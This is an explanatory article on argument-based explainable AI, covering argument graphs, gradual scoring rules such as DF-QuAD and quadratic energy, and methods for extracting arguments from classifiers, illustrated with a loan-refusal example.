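# Extracting explanations and arguments from AI systems, and their relation to persuasion and bias

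## Explanations, arguments and how an argument graph is scored

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to explain the outputs of AI systems. Researchers were already working on this problem for rule-based expert systems around 1990. Much of the field now studies classifiers, neural networks and language models, whose inner workings are harder to follow. One approach presents an explanation as a set of arguments. An argument here is a claim together with a reason for or against it, and an argument graph is a diagram whose nodes are arguments and whose links show which arguments attack or support others. A program can then compute how strong each argument is, taking the others into account. Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative XAI*, surveyed explanations of this type for film recommenders, classifiers, planners and scheduling software.

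Arguments are also how people usually persuade each other, which makes them an awkward way to explain a system's output. A set of reasons can persuade a reader without matching anything the system computed, and it can leave out an unfair reason that affected the result.

Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to approve or refuse loans, and it refuses one. The bank could send the applicant a list of feature weights, in which two missed card payments count 0.31 towards refusal and a recent pay rise counts 0.15 against it. It could send a written reason, such as that the applicant's payment record indicates a high risk of default. Or it could give the missed payments as a reason for refusing and the pay rise as a reason against, with a figure for how much each counted.

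The list of weights is closest to the numbers inside the system. Čyras and colleagues observe that the methods that produce such lists already resemble argument, since they link inputs to outputs by positive and negative weights. But the applicant can't learn from a weight why missed payments matter, or what would count as an answer to the point. A written reason is easier to read, but nothing guarantees that it reflects the computation behind the refusal, and a language model could write an equally fluent reason for an approval. Reasons for and against give the applicant something specific to dispute, which also matters legally. A decision is contestable if a person can change it by challenging a stated reason, and Rago (2024), in *A Little of That Human Touch*, points to Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to contest automated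 decisions about them.

### Explaining an output and arguing that it is right

An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may want an explanation of what led to the refusal or an argument that justifies it. In *Argument and Explanation*, the psychologists Hahn and Tešić (2023) explain why people conflate the two. Both answer "why" questions by giving reasons. In Carl Hempel's covering law model, a classic account in the philosophy of science, an explanation is an argument. For example, one explains where the sun stands today by deducing its position from the laws of planetary motion and its position at some earlier time.

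An argument typically tries to change someone's belief in a claim that is still uncertain, whereas an explanation can concern something that nobody doubts. Hahn and Tešić illustrate this with a piece of nibbled cheese in a kitchen. A mouse explains the tooth marks in the cheese, but it is not an argument for believing they are there, because anyone can see them. The nibbled cheese is, however, an argument that there is a mouse.

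The refused applicant is in the same position as the person looking at the cheese. The refusal is certain, since the letter has arrived, and whatever caused the classifier to refuse the loan explains it. It is uncertain whether the applicant would have defaulted, so the bank needs an argument that they would have. "You missed two payments" can be both the explanation and the argument if the missed payments led to the refusal. If the classifier instead refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, a letter citing the missed payments may still give a decent argument for refusing, but it doesn't explain the refusal.

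The word "argument" adds to the confusion because it has several senses. Hahn and Tešić distinguish a reason on its own, a claim together with the reasons for it, and the social activity of exchanging claims and counter-claims. Computational argumentation, the branch of AI that argument graphs come from, mostly uses the second sense. It represents exchanges between people only indirectly, through the links between these units of claim and reasons.

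### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the system reached its output. It is persuasive if it makes people more likely to accept the output, whether the output is right or wrong. Rago similarly separates measures that concern only the AI model, such as faithfulness, from measures that concern its users, such as whether they understand or trust it. The user-centred measures are harder to define and often subjective, and Rago notes that the literature has few user studies.

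A high score for faithfulness is no evidence of a high score for persuasiveness, or vice versa. The letter that cites missed payments when the decision was based on the postcode is unfaithful, but most readers would find it convincing. A complete printout of four hundred weights might be perfectly faithful without persuading anyone.

There is reason to expect explanations to persuade people even when they contain little information. Hahn and Tešić review psychological findings that giving an explanation raises people's confidence in a claim, including claims that a possible future event will happen or that a doubtful past event did happen. Some studies suggest that people use explanations to support a claim when there is little or no evidence for it. So a rise in users' trust after an explanation is weak evidence that the explanation was good. Hahn and Tešić therefore want researchers who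 study AI explanations to examine what *should* convince a rational person as well as what does convince people, so that trust tracks the quality of the system. A later section covers experiments that measure how often explanations lead people to accept wrong answers from AI systems.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Čyras and colleagues sort argument-based explanations by how the argument graph relates to the system it explains:

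- An intrinsic explanation comes from a system that itself reaches its decisions by argumentation, so the graph is part of the machinery.
- A complete explanation comes from a system that works in some other way but that researchers can translate into an argument graph without loss. Their example is PageRank, the algorithm that scores web pages by the links between them: the pages and links become arguments, and the argument strengths are the PageRank scores themselves.
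- An approximate explanation rests on a translation that leaves something out, as happens with several recommenders and neural networks.

Even an intrinsic explanation may be faithful to only part of a system. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one, and a fixed calculation then turns the scores into a verdict. The argument graph is faithful to that calculation by construction, but it doesn't explain how the language model came up with the arguments or the scores. Freedman and colleagues contrast this with a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, where there is no guarantee even that the answer follows from the steps.

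### Bias in decisions and bias in judgement

"Bias" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the loan can illustrate all of them.

A decision bias is a systematic effect of an input attribute on a system's decisions, whether or not that effect is fair. Lenders want some decision biases. For example, a loan classifier that refuses more people with low incomes has a decision bias with respect to income, and few people would object to that in principle.

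Discrimination is unjustified worse treatment of a group, usually one defined by a protected feature, an attribute such as race or sex that decisions should not depend on. One common test is statistical parity, which *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes as an equal probability of the desirable outcome in different groups. If a bank approves 70 of every 100 men and 50 of every 100 women, the parity gap is 0.20. This gap establishes a decision bias with respect to sex, but not whether the difference is justified. Other tests may give a different result for the same bank, so the choice of measure is part of the moral question. Predictive equality, for example, compares how often the classifier is wrong about members of each group.

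A cognitive bias is a systematic error in human judgement, so the bias is in the person reading the explanation. Hahn and Tešić describe the "illusion of explanatory depth": people struggle to explain how everyday systems work, and they overrate the explanations they do produce. Researchers also apply the term "bias" to machines. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, cite work in which language models show something like confirmation bias when outside evidence conflicts with information already encoded in them.

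These kinds of bias can occur together. A loan officer with a cognitive bias towards fluent explanations may accept a classifier's discriminatory refusal because the letter explaining it reads well. Correcting both biases would require repairing the classifier and training the officer, since neither step would fix the other problem.

### Dung's attack graphs

The formal study of argument graphs largely goes back to *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). The paper defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation recording which arguments attack which. The framework does not represent what an argument is about or how plausible it sounds.

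In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first speaker says that talks are impossible because the second's government does not recognise the first's. The second answers that the lack of recognition is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, so neither speaker has won yet. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which justifies not recognising it. This new argument attacks the second speaker's reply and is not itself attacked.

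To determine who has won, Dung defines a few properties of sets of arguments. A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set if the set defends it, meaning that the set attacks every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is *admissible*. The *grounded extension* is the most cautious set of arguments that a reasoner can hold on these terms. In a finite graph, a simple procedure finds it. The procedure starts with the empty set, adds every argument that has no attackers, and then repeatedly adds every argument that the set defends until nothing changes. In the quarrel, the first pass adds the terrorism argument. That argument attacks the second speaker's reply, which defends the first speaker's opening argument, so the second pass adds the opening argument too. A third pass adds nothing,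 so both of the first speaker's arguments stand.

The procedure sometimes returns nothing, as in Dung's "Nixon diamond" example. One argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist, since he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not, since he was a Republican. The two arguments attack each other and no other argument settles the conflict, so the grounded extension is empty. A bolder reasoner may accept either argument, since each alone forms an admissible set that cannot be enlarged. Dung calls such a set a preferred extension.

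An argument graph that contains only attacks leaves out much of what matters in a loan decision. Each argument is either accepted or rejected, so a weak objection that goes unanswered defeats its target as completely as a strong one. Arguments also can't support each other directly. A reason can help a claim only by attacking something that attacks it, and Rago cites user studies in which people treated this kind of defence as different from support.

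### Supports, base scores and strengths

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, has four parts: a finite set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation that shares no links with the attack relation, and a function that gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1. The base score is the argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. A *gradual semantics* is a rule that computes each argument's final strength from the base scores and the links.

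The builder of an argument graph can take base scores from several sources. Freedman and colleagues ask a language model how confident it is in each argument. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Potyka, 2018) suggests using the track record of the expert who put the argument forward. If the expert has made five correct assessments and two wrong ones, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to steady the estimate gives a base score of 6/9, or about 0.67. Adding ten of each instead gives about 0.56. When there is no information, 0.5 is the usual choice.

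Most scoring rules in use work in two steps. An aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into a single number, and an influence function uses that number to move the argument's strength up or down from its base score. If the graph has no loops, the program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, whose strengths are just their base scores. It then scores each remaining argument once, after its attackers and supporters. If the graph has loops, some rules can keep updating the strengths forever without settling on a value. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a continuous version of the rule solves this problem in all known cases.

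Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, introduced one of the best-known rules, DF-QuAD. Write b for an argument's base score, a₁, a₂ and so on for the strengths of its attackers, and s₁, s₂ and so on for the strengths of its supporters. DF-QuAD first combines each side separately:

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

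A side with no arguments counts as 0. Two supporters of 0.5 combine to 0.75, so each extra supporter adds something but the total never passes 1. The strength of the argument is then

b + (1 − b)(S − A) if the supporters are stronger, and

b − b(A − S) otherwise.

An argument's score moves from its base score toward 1 if its supporters are stronger, or toward 0 if its attackers are stronger. The fraction of the distance it moves equals the difference in strength between the two sides.

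Potyka's alternative is the quadratic energy model. It adds strengths up instead of multiplying, and calls the result the energy:

E = (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (a₁ + a₂ + …)

It then passes the energy through an influence function,

h(x) = x² / (1 + x²) when x is above 0, and h(x) = 0 otherwise,

and the strength of the argument is

b + (1 − b)·h(E) − b·h(−E).

Potyka pictures three forces acting on an argument's strength. Supporters push it towards 1, attackers push it towards 0, and a force like gravity pulls it back to the argument's base score. The formula gives the strength at which these forces balance.

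Ayoobi and colleagues omit the square from the influence function h, printing it as x / (1 + x). Potyka's own definition has the square, as do the versions in Freedman and colleagues and Han and colleagues. Squaring reduces the effect of small disagreements between the two sides. For example, an energy of 0.4 gives h = 0.14 with the square and 0.29 without it. The two versions agree at an energy of 1, and above that the squared one is larger. Anyone comparing published strengths under "quadratic energy" has to check which formula produced them.

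### A refusal scored under two rules

Suppose the claim "the bank should refuse this application" has a base score of 0.5, and the bank refuses whenever the claim's strength is above 0.5. The argument that the applicant missed two card payments supports the claim with strength 0.8. The argument that the applicant's pay has risen attacks it with strength 0.4.

Under DF-QuAD, the difference between the sides is 0.4, so the claim moves 40% of the way from 0.5 to 1 and reaches 0.70. Under quadratic energy, E is also 0.4, but h(0.4) = 0.16/1.16, or about 0.138, so the claim reaches 0.57. Without squaring E, it would reach 0.64. The loan is refused under both rules.

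The applicant now replies that the missed payments were the card company's mistake. This new argument has strength 0.5 and attacks the missed-payments argument, not the claim itself. DF-QuAD halves the strength of the missed-payments argument from 0.8 to 0.4, which exactly balances the pay rise, so the claim returns to 0.5. The reply has less effect under quadratic energy, where h(0.5) is 0.2, so the missed-payments argument loses a fifth of its strength and falls to 0.64.

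| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, before the reply | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Claim that the bank should refuse, before the reply | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Missed payments, after the reply | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Claim that the bank should refuse, after the reply | 0.50 | 0.53 |

So the applicant's challenge succeeds under DF-QuAD and fails under quadratic energy, even though the facts, links and base scores are the same. The choice of rule also determines how strong a reply must be to contest a decision successfully. Under DF-QuAD, any reply stronger than 0.5 would push the claim below the midpoint. Under quadratic energy, a single attacker can never remove more than half of an argument's base score, since h(1) is one half. Even a reply with the maximum strength of 1 would only lower the missed-payments argument to 0.4 and the claim to 0.5.

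It also changes the explanation drawn from the graph. A simple way to measure an argument's contribution is to delete it and see how much the claim's score changes. In the graph before the reply was added, deletion under DF-QuAD gives the missed payments a contribution of +0.40 and the pay rise −0.20, so the missed payments look twice as important. Under quadratic energy, the contributions are +0.14 and −0.13, so the two look about equally important.

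Yin and colleagues use differences of this kind to answer "why this rather than that?", which is often what people mean when they ask "why?". In their toy example, a classifier identifies an animal as a zebra. Every argument has a base score of 0.5, and the scoring rule is DF-QuAD. Having stripes and being a herbivore both support "zebra", which ends at 0.875, while "horse" and "tiger" each end at 0.5. Deleting the stripes lowers "zebra" to 0.75 and raises "horse" to 0.75, so the stripes explain why the animal is a zebra rather than a horse. Being a herbivore explains why it is a zebra rather than a tiger. A refused applicant could likewise ask why the bank turned down this loan rather than a smaller one, and should get a different answer than if they had just asked "why?".

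### The rule as an assumption

The loan example is not an isolated case. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) scores a small debate about AI and jobs, in which a claim with base score 0.5 has one attacker scored 0.9 and two supporters scored 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.19, quadratic energy gives it 0.37, and the restricted Euler-based semantics gives it 0.41. All three scores are below 0.5, but 0.19 makes the claim look hopeless, while 0.41 makes it look only doubtful.

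Each rule also behaves oddly in some cases. DF-QuAD saturates. Rago, Čyras and Toni (2016) prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that a single attacker or supporter of strength 1 brings its whole side to the maximum, so any others on that side make no difference. One supporter of strength 1 therefore cancels out two attackers of strength 1, and the claim keeps its base score. The Euler-based rule never moves an argument whose base score is 0 or 1, whatever attacks or supports it. Quadratic energy depends only on the difference between the total strengths of the attackers and the supporters. Alfano and colleagues calculate that a claim with base score 1 ends at 0.2 whether it has two attackers and no supporters or 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters, all of strength 1.

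Alfano and colleagues think the second of these debates is close to a draw and should be scored as one. They propose replacing the energy with the squared difference between the two sides' totals, divided by their combined strength and given the sign of the original difference. Seven certain attackers against five certain supporters then give −4/12, or −1/3, and leave the claim at 0.9. This intuition is reasonable, but it is hard to see what would prove it, and anyone who thinks two unanswered objections should count the same however long the debate is will prefer the old rule. Formal postulates do not settle the matter, since by Alfano and colleagues' own account the existing rules satisfy most of them. The section on reading neural networks as argument graphs discusses another rule, which reproduces the arithmetic of a simple neural network.

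How much the choice of scoring rule matters depends on the graph. Freedman and colleagues checked claims with seven or eight language models on three datasets and scored the arguments under both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. The two rules' accuracy never differed by more than five percentage points. In the simplest setting, with one layer of arguments and a base score of 0.5 for the claim, their accuracy was identical for every model on every dataset. The arithmetic explains that result if each claim has one supporter and one attacker, as in the paper's illustrated example. Both rules then score the claim above 0.5 exactly when the supporter is stronger than the attacker, so they always give the same verdict, although the scores themselves can differ.

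With more arguments, DF-QuAD and quadratic energy can move a claim's score in opposite directions. For example, a claim with a base score of 0.5 might have one attacker of 0.9 and three supporters of 0.4 each. DF-QuAD combines the supporters to 0.78, which is less than 0.9, so the claim drops to 0.44. Quadratic energy adds them up to 1.2, which is more than 0.9, so the claim rises to 0.54. The choice of rule determines whether three middling reasons outweigh one strong one, so a bank that adopts either rule has taken a position on that question before it receives any applications.

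## Extracting arguments from a classifier's inputs and outputs

A bank that already has a loan classifier does not have to write an argument graph by hand. It can often derive one from the features that go into the classifier and the probability that comes out. This is easiest for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number (its coefficient), adds up the results, and then adds a constant called the intercept. Logistic regression, the most common linear classifier, turns the total z into a probability with the formula

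p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

so that a total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the bank's model predicts the probability of refusal and has an intercept of −0.5. Missed payments have a coefficient of 0.6, so an applicant's two missed payments contribute +1.2. Pay rises have a coefficient of −0.1 per percentage point, so a 4% rise contributes −0.4. With the intercept, the total is 0.3, which gives a probability of about 0.57, so the bank refuses the loan. The missed payments are a reason for refusing and the pay rise is a reason against. The intercept sets the starting point, so someone with no missed payments and no pay rise would have a refusal probability of 0.38.

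### Data, warrants and claims

Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, describes how to turn such a sum into arguments, using terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A *claim* rests on *data*, which are facts about the particular case, and a *warrant* is the general rule that links the data to the claim. In the loan example:

- The claim is that the bank should refuse the application.
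- The datum is that the applicant has missed relatively many payments.
- The warrant is that the model associates more missed payments with a higher probability of refusal.

The datum comes from the feature's contribution to the total, and the warrant from the sign of its coefficient. The pay rise gives an argument against refusal in the same way. Berman's *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses an earlier and simpler version of the method. It measures the force of an argument by the size of the contribution, so the missed payments have three times the force of the pay rise.

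The word "relatively" needs something to compare with, and Berman makes this explicit. If β is the coefficient, X the applicant's value and R the value for some reference person, the feature contributes

β(X − R).

The calculation above used an applicant with a spotless record as the reference. If the bank instead compares this applicant with an average one, who has missed three payments, the contribution of missed payments is 0.6 × (2 − 3) = −0.6. The applicant's two missed payments now count against refusal because they are fewer than average. The starting point rises from −0.5 to 1.3, but the total is still 0.3, so the probability is unchanged. The contributions now explain why the probability is lower than an average applicant's 0.79, rather than why it is higher than a spotless applicant's 0.38. Both explanations are true, but a bank that wanted to seem lenient would prefer the comparison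 with the average applicant. A later section covers misleading selections of true explanations.

Berman built the method into a prototype of a tool that Swedish spine clinics use to predict how patients will fare after surgery. The prototype compares each patient with the average past patient who has the same diagnosis. A patient who rates their back pain at 4 out of 10 has relatively mild pain compared with the average patient, at about 6, and this raises the predicted chance of success. If the comparison were instead with an ideal candidate for surgery, whose pain is 1, the same rating would count as relatively severe and lower the predicted chance.

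A warrant can also include a limit on the size of the effect. The slope of the logistic curve is never more than one quarter, so one more missed payment can add at most 0.6/4, or 15 percentage points, to the probability of refusal. One warrant in the spinal tool is that lower disability raises the calculated probability of a successful outcome by up to 33 percentage points.

### What an unstated warrant hides

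People rarely state their warrants. "Let's walk along Walnut Street. It's shorter" makes sense because the listener fills in the rule that shorter walks are better. An argument with a missing premise is called an *enthymeme*. Berman found that people regularly explained their judgements this way in recorded medical conversations and in an experiment where they discussed an AI system's personality assessments.

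The listener may fill in the wrong rule. Berman imagines a bank that adds up the digits of each applicant's annual income and grants the loan if the sum is even. Sam earns €31,000, and the digits add up to 4, so Sam gets the loan. The bank tells every applicant that it decided "on the basis of your income". This is always true, but a high earner who gets the loan will wrongly conclude that their income was high enough, and a low earner who is rejected will wrongly conclude that theirs was too low.

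With a linear model, a listener can correctly infer the unstated warrant if the datum shows whether the patient's value is relatively high or low. Suppose the tool gives "relatively mild back pain" as a reason to expect success. It does so only if β(X − R) is positive. Mild pain means that X − R is negative, so β must be negative too. The model therefore predicts better results for patients with less pain, whatever their other features, which is the rule a listener would naturally supply. A listener can also infer the unstated fact about the patient from a stated warrant. But a listener told only "Your back pain level is 4" might guess the warrant wrong, because 4 could be high or low.

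Berman makes the same objection to building arguments from SHAP and LIME, two standard feature-attribution methods. Both give each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered a particular prediction. SHAP averages the feature's effect over different combinations of the other features, and LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near the input. These numbers provide data for an argument but no warrant, because they don't show what general rule the classifier learned. If LIME gives someone's score of 0.34 for liking danceable music as the main reason they were classified as introverted, the rule might cover everyone below a threshold, or only people near 0.34 who also like loud music.

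Four orthopaedic surgeons, one of them a research collaborator, tried an early version of the spinal prototype. One surgeon wrote an explanation for an imaginary patient that agreed with the model's reasoning. Another participant asked whether satisfaction rises or falls steadily with age or follows "a curve rather than linear". Berman checked the data and found a slight curve with a peak at around 35. The stated warrant let a doctor spot a simplification in the model, which a list of important features would probably not have done. A design workshop with four surgeons can't show that such explanations improve decisions, and a faithful explanation doesn't make the predictions good. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.69 for predicting satisfaction, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

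### A recipe for other classifiers

Rago describes a more general procedure with three steps:

1. List the parts of the system that could serve as arguments, and the pairs of them that a link could connect.
2. Fix the conditions under which a link counts as an attack or a support.
3. For a given input, check each candidate link and keep those that meet a condition.

This reverses the usual order, in which a gradual semantics computes strengths from the links. Here the numbers already exist, as probabilities or sentiment scores, and the procedure looks for links that would account for them. One property of a sensible semantics is that strengthening a supporter never weakens its target. The procedure turns this property into a condition for labelling links. If increasing one quantity increases another, it labels the link between them a support. Berman's method follows the same pattern, with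 features as the candidate arguments and the sign of each contribution as the condition.

The person who applies the recipe has to choose the conditions, and this choice affects what the links mean. In a system that aggregates film reviews, for example, the candidate links run from parts to wholes, such as from a film's acting to the film itself. If reviewers liked the film overall, praise for the acting supports its rating and complaints about the plot attack it. If they disliked the film, complaints about the plot support the low rating and praise for the acting attacks it. A "support" link therefore marks a reason for the system's verdict, whether that reason is praise or criticism. This is a reasonable way to explain one film's rating, but someone comparing two films could easily mistake support links for praise in both cases.

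Some explanations of this kind need only the system's inputs and outputs. Others use its internal parts, such as the hidden neurons that are turned into arguments in the next section.

### Text patterns that argue with each other

A list of contributions treats every reason as independent, which works badly when some reasons are special cases of others. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) addresses this with AXPLR, a method that explains logistic regression models whose features are word patterns, such as "the word 'nothing' followed within a few words by a positive word".

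Their example is the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant." Four patterns match it. "Better" contributes +1.2 towards a positive verdict, "hot sausages" +0.5, "nothing" −0.4 and "nothing better" −0.9. With an intercept of −0.1, the total is 0.3, as in the loan example, so the model calls the review positive with a probability of 0.57. An ordinary list would put "better" first, even though "nothing better" offsets most of its weight.

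AXPLR makes each matched pattern an argument for one of the two classes, with the size of its weight as the base score. These base scores can exceed 1, unlike those in the previous section. The intercept becomes a *default argument*, which represents the verdict that the model would reach if no patterns matched. Two patterns get a link if one is more specific than the other, meaning that every text that matches the first also matches the second, and no third matched pattern lies between them. The link is a support if the patterns favour the same class and an attack if they favour opposite classes. An argument's strength is

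its base score + the sum of its supporters' shares − the sum of its attackers' shares,

where an argument's share is its own strength divided by the number of links that leave it.

The links can point in either direction. In a top-down graph, specific patterns attack or support general ones, and the most general patterns act on the default argument. A bottom-up graph reverses this order, so the most specific patterns act on the default argument. The strengths for the sausage review are as follows.

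| Argument | Class it favours | Base score | Strength, top-down | Strength, bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nothing better" | negative | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "nothing" | negative | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| "better" | positive | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| "hot sausages" | positive | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Default | negative | 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

In the top-down graph, "nothing better" has a strength of 0.9, split equally between two outgoing links, so it adds 0.45 to "nothing" and subtracts 0.45 from "better". In the bottom-up graph, "nothing" adds 0.4 to "nothing better" and "better" subtracts 1.2, leaving "nothing better" with a strength of 0.1. The default argument ends with a strength of −0.3 in both graphs. Because this is negative, AXPLR reverses the default's class from negative to positive and changes its strength to 0.3. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni prove that both graphs always give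 the same prediction as the original model.

But the two graphs give different main reasons for the verdict. The short form of an AXPLR explanation lists only the arguments that act directly on the default. In the top-down graph, the strongest reason listed for a positive verdict is "better", at 0.75. In the bottom-up graph, "better" isn't on the list, and the strongest reason is "hot sausages". Nothing in the logistic regression settles which is right, because it only adds weights together. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni acknowledge that the strengths of the individual patterns don't exist in the model and rest on an assumption about how to share them out. The explanation therefore matches the model's verdict exactly, but how it divides credit among the patterns depends partly on design choices.

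Both graphs do expose a mistake, at least. "Nothing better than" is high praise in English, and the model counts it as a complaint.

The default argument matters most in a filter for spam text messages. It favours "not spam" with a base score of 5.8, far above the model's other base scores, so a message that matches no patterns has a spam probability of about 0.3%. On the test set, messages that the model labelled as spam had about 36 arguments on average, counting both sides, and genuine messages that it labelled correctly had about 7. The spam messages that it missed had about 19, which suggests that they contained some evidence of spam but not enough to overcome the default. An explanation that left out the default argument could make such a miss look inexplicable, because most of the reasons shown might favour "spam".

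Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested AXPLR with people in two ways. In the first, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated whether patterns and phrases from clothing reviews indicated a positive or negative review, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the scores in the explanations. The correlations were 0.50 to 0.53 for the ordinary list of contributions. For the strengths of the arguments acting directly on the default, they were 0.63 to 0.69 in the top-down graph and 0.60 to 0.63 in the bottom-up graph. Raters barely agreed with each other about spam messages, so the spam results are weak evidence. This test measures how well the explanations match people's existing views, not how faithfully they describe the model. If the model uses a pattern for a strange reason, a faithful explanation should be strange too.

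The second test measured whether explanations helped people detect fake hotel reviews, a task at which untrained people do little better than chance. Each of 100 participants judged ten reviews, studied ten more with answers and explanations, and then judged the first ten again, once unaided and once with explanations but without the model's verdicts. The test compared four types of explanation: a short version of AXPLR, an expandable version, the ordinary list, and highlighted words from a different linear classifier. Average scores started between 5.2 and 5.7 out of 10 and did not improve when participants judged the reviews again unaided. With explanations, they rose to between 6.6 and 6.8, with no significant difference between the four types.

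The models scored 8.2 and 9.4 on the same reviews, so people would have done better by copying them. Some may have tried to do so by inferring the hidden verdict from the colours of the highlighting. One participant who got eight right said that a review was deceptive "If it has more red than green". No participant with the expandable version said that its extra layers were useful.

Most such methods get less testing than this. In *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) also criticise the field for its lack of usable software.

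### Descriptive accuracy and the comparison with SHAP

Suppose a medical system predicts that a patient is at high risk of a disease and cites a high value in a blood test. The patient changes their diet and brings the value down, but the prediction stays the same, because the blood value never affected it. Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, use this example to motivate a requirement that an explanation correspond to how the system works. They define three versions of it for classifiers that output probabilities:

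- *Naive* descriptive accuracy requires that every feature in the explanation matter at least a little. For each one, there must be some other value that would change the probability of the output if all other features stayed the same.
- *Dialectical* descriptive accuracy also requires the right sign. If a feature supports the output, then every other value it could take must give the output a lower probability. If it attacks the output, every other value must give a higher one.
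- *Structural* descriptive accuracy applies to classifiers with a known internal layout, such as one that first predicts a drop in consumer confidence and then uses that to predict something else. Every link in the explanation must also exist in the layout.

Albini and colleagues prove that neither SHAP nor LIME guarantees any of these. In their toy example, a classifier predicts a "problematic external event" from four yes-or-no facts about an economy, all of which are true. SHAP gives the devaluation of the currency a small positive weight of 0.03. Yet the predicted probability would be the same if the currency had not lost value and the other three facts were unchanged. The weight is nonzero because devaluation does matter in this classifier when the housing market is unhealthy and the news is not negative, and SHAP averages over combinations like that one. The weight therefore describes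 the feature's typical effect, but a user who hopes to change this result needs to know the feature's effect in this case.

Albini and colleagues follow Rago's recipe, with the dialectical definition as the condition for a link, to show that all three requirements can be met. Their method, DARX, considers only the links in the classifier's layout and keeps those that meet this condition. In the economic example, negative news supports a drop in consumer confidence, a healthy housing market attacks it, and the drop supports the external event. The share price trend attacks the external event directly, and devaluation does not appear.

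They also measured how often the reasons from SHAP and LIME broke the rules on seven real classifiers. These are the average percentages over 100 inputs.

| Classifier's dataset | SHAP, naive | SHAP, dialectical | LIME, naive | LIME, dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0 | 16 | 0 | 17 |
| German | 0 | 55 | 0 | 50 |
| California | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Insurance | 0 | 79 | 60 | 93 |
| Child | 0 | 75 | 64 | 91 |
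| HELOC | 52 | 94 | 62 | 98 |
| LendingClub | 16 | 94 | 73 | 99 |

The last four classifiers have intermediate steps, which SHAP and LIME normally ignore. When Albini and colleagues applied SHAP to each step separately, dialectical violations on those four fell to between 21% and 78%.

These figures probably overstate how often SHAP misleads people. The dialectical rule requires *every* other value of a feature to push the probability the same way, so a middling value usually fails. In Berman's example of a patient with a pain level of 4, lower levels would raise the predicted chance of success and higher levels would reduce it. "Relatively mild back pain" therefore breaks the dialectical rule, although it is a good reason when the patient is compared with an average one. DARX would leave the patient's pain out. The naive violations are harder to excuse, since they involve features that make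 no difference to the prediction when changed alone.

Even the naive rule can miss the reasons for a decision. If a bank refuses anyone who has either a past bankruptcy or an unpaid court debt, and an applicant has both, removing either one alone doesn't change the outcome. Neither passes the test, so the explanation of the refusal is empty. SHAP would divide the credit between them, which seems closer to the truth. Albini and colleagues restrict what an explanation may include, but leave what it must include for later work.

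Their user study tested whether people read the arrows in a DARX diagram the way the dialectical rule assumes. The 40 of 72 participants who passed the attention checks mostly expected an extra supporting reason to raise the probability and an extra attacking reason to lower it. This justifies the rule as an account of what people take "support" to mean. But the study did not compare DARX with SHAP or check whether anyone made better decisions with DARX.

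### Correlated features and interactions

When two features usually vary together, a linear model can divide their joint effect between them in counterintuitive ways. Berman gives the example of the severity and duration of back pain. Both might go with worse results from surgery, yet one could have a positive coefficient. It could then be true that "the model associates a long duration of back pain with being satisfied with surgery" even though patients with long-lasting back pain are not more likely to be satisfied. Berman therefore prefers warrants that mention the model. A busy reader may miss this distinction. In the workshop, a surgeon suggested several replacements for the words "is estimated", including "results have previously shown", which would have turned a statement about the model into one about patients. The prototype's warrants use "calculated" instead.

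Correlated features also cause problems for tests that change one feature and hold the rest fixed, as the tests for descriptive accuracy do. For example, lowering an applicant's age from 60 to 20 but leaving their 35 years of employment unchanged creates an impossible applicant. The classifier will still return a probability, but its training data included no such person, so the resulting "reason" may reflect little more than how the classifier extrapolates.

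Interactions between features are worse for warrants, because the same fact can count in opposite directions. Suppose a more complex loan classifier counts a recent pay rise in favour of applicants in long-term jobs but against those who have just changed employer. An applicant in a long-term job who learns, correctly, that their pay rise counted in their favour will naturally conclude that pay rises help. If they then change jobs for more money before applying again, the pay rise will count against them. The explanation was accurate for the first application, but no single warrant about pay rises would have been true of the classifier.

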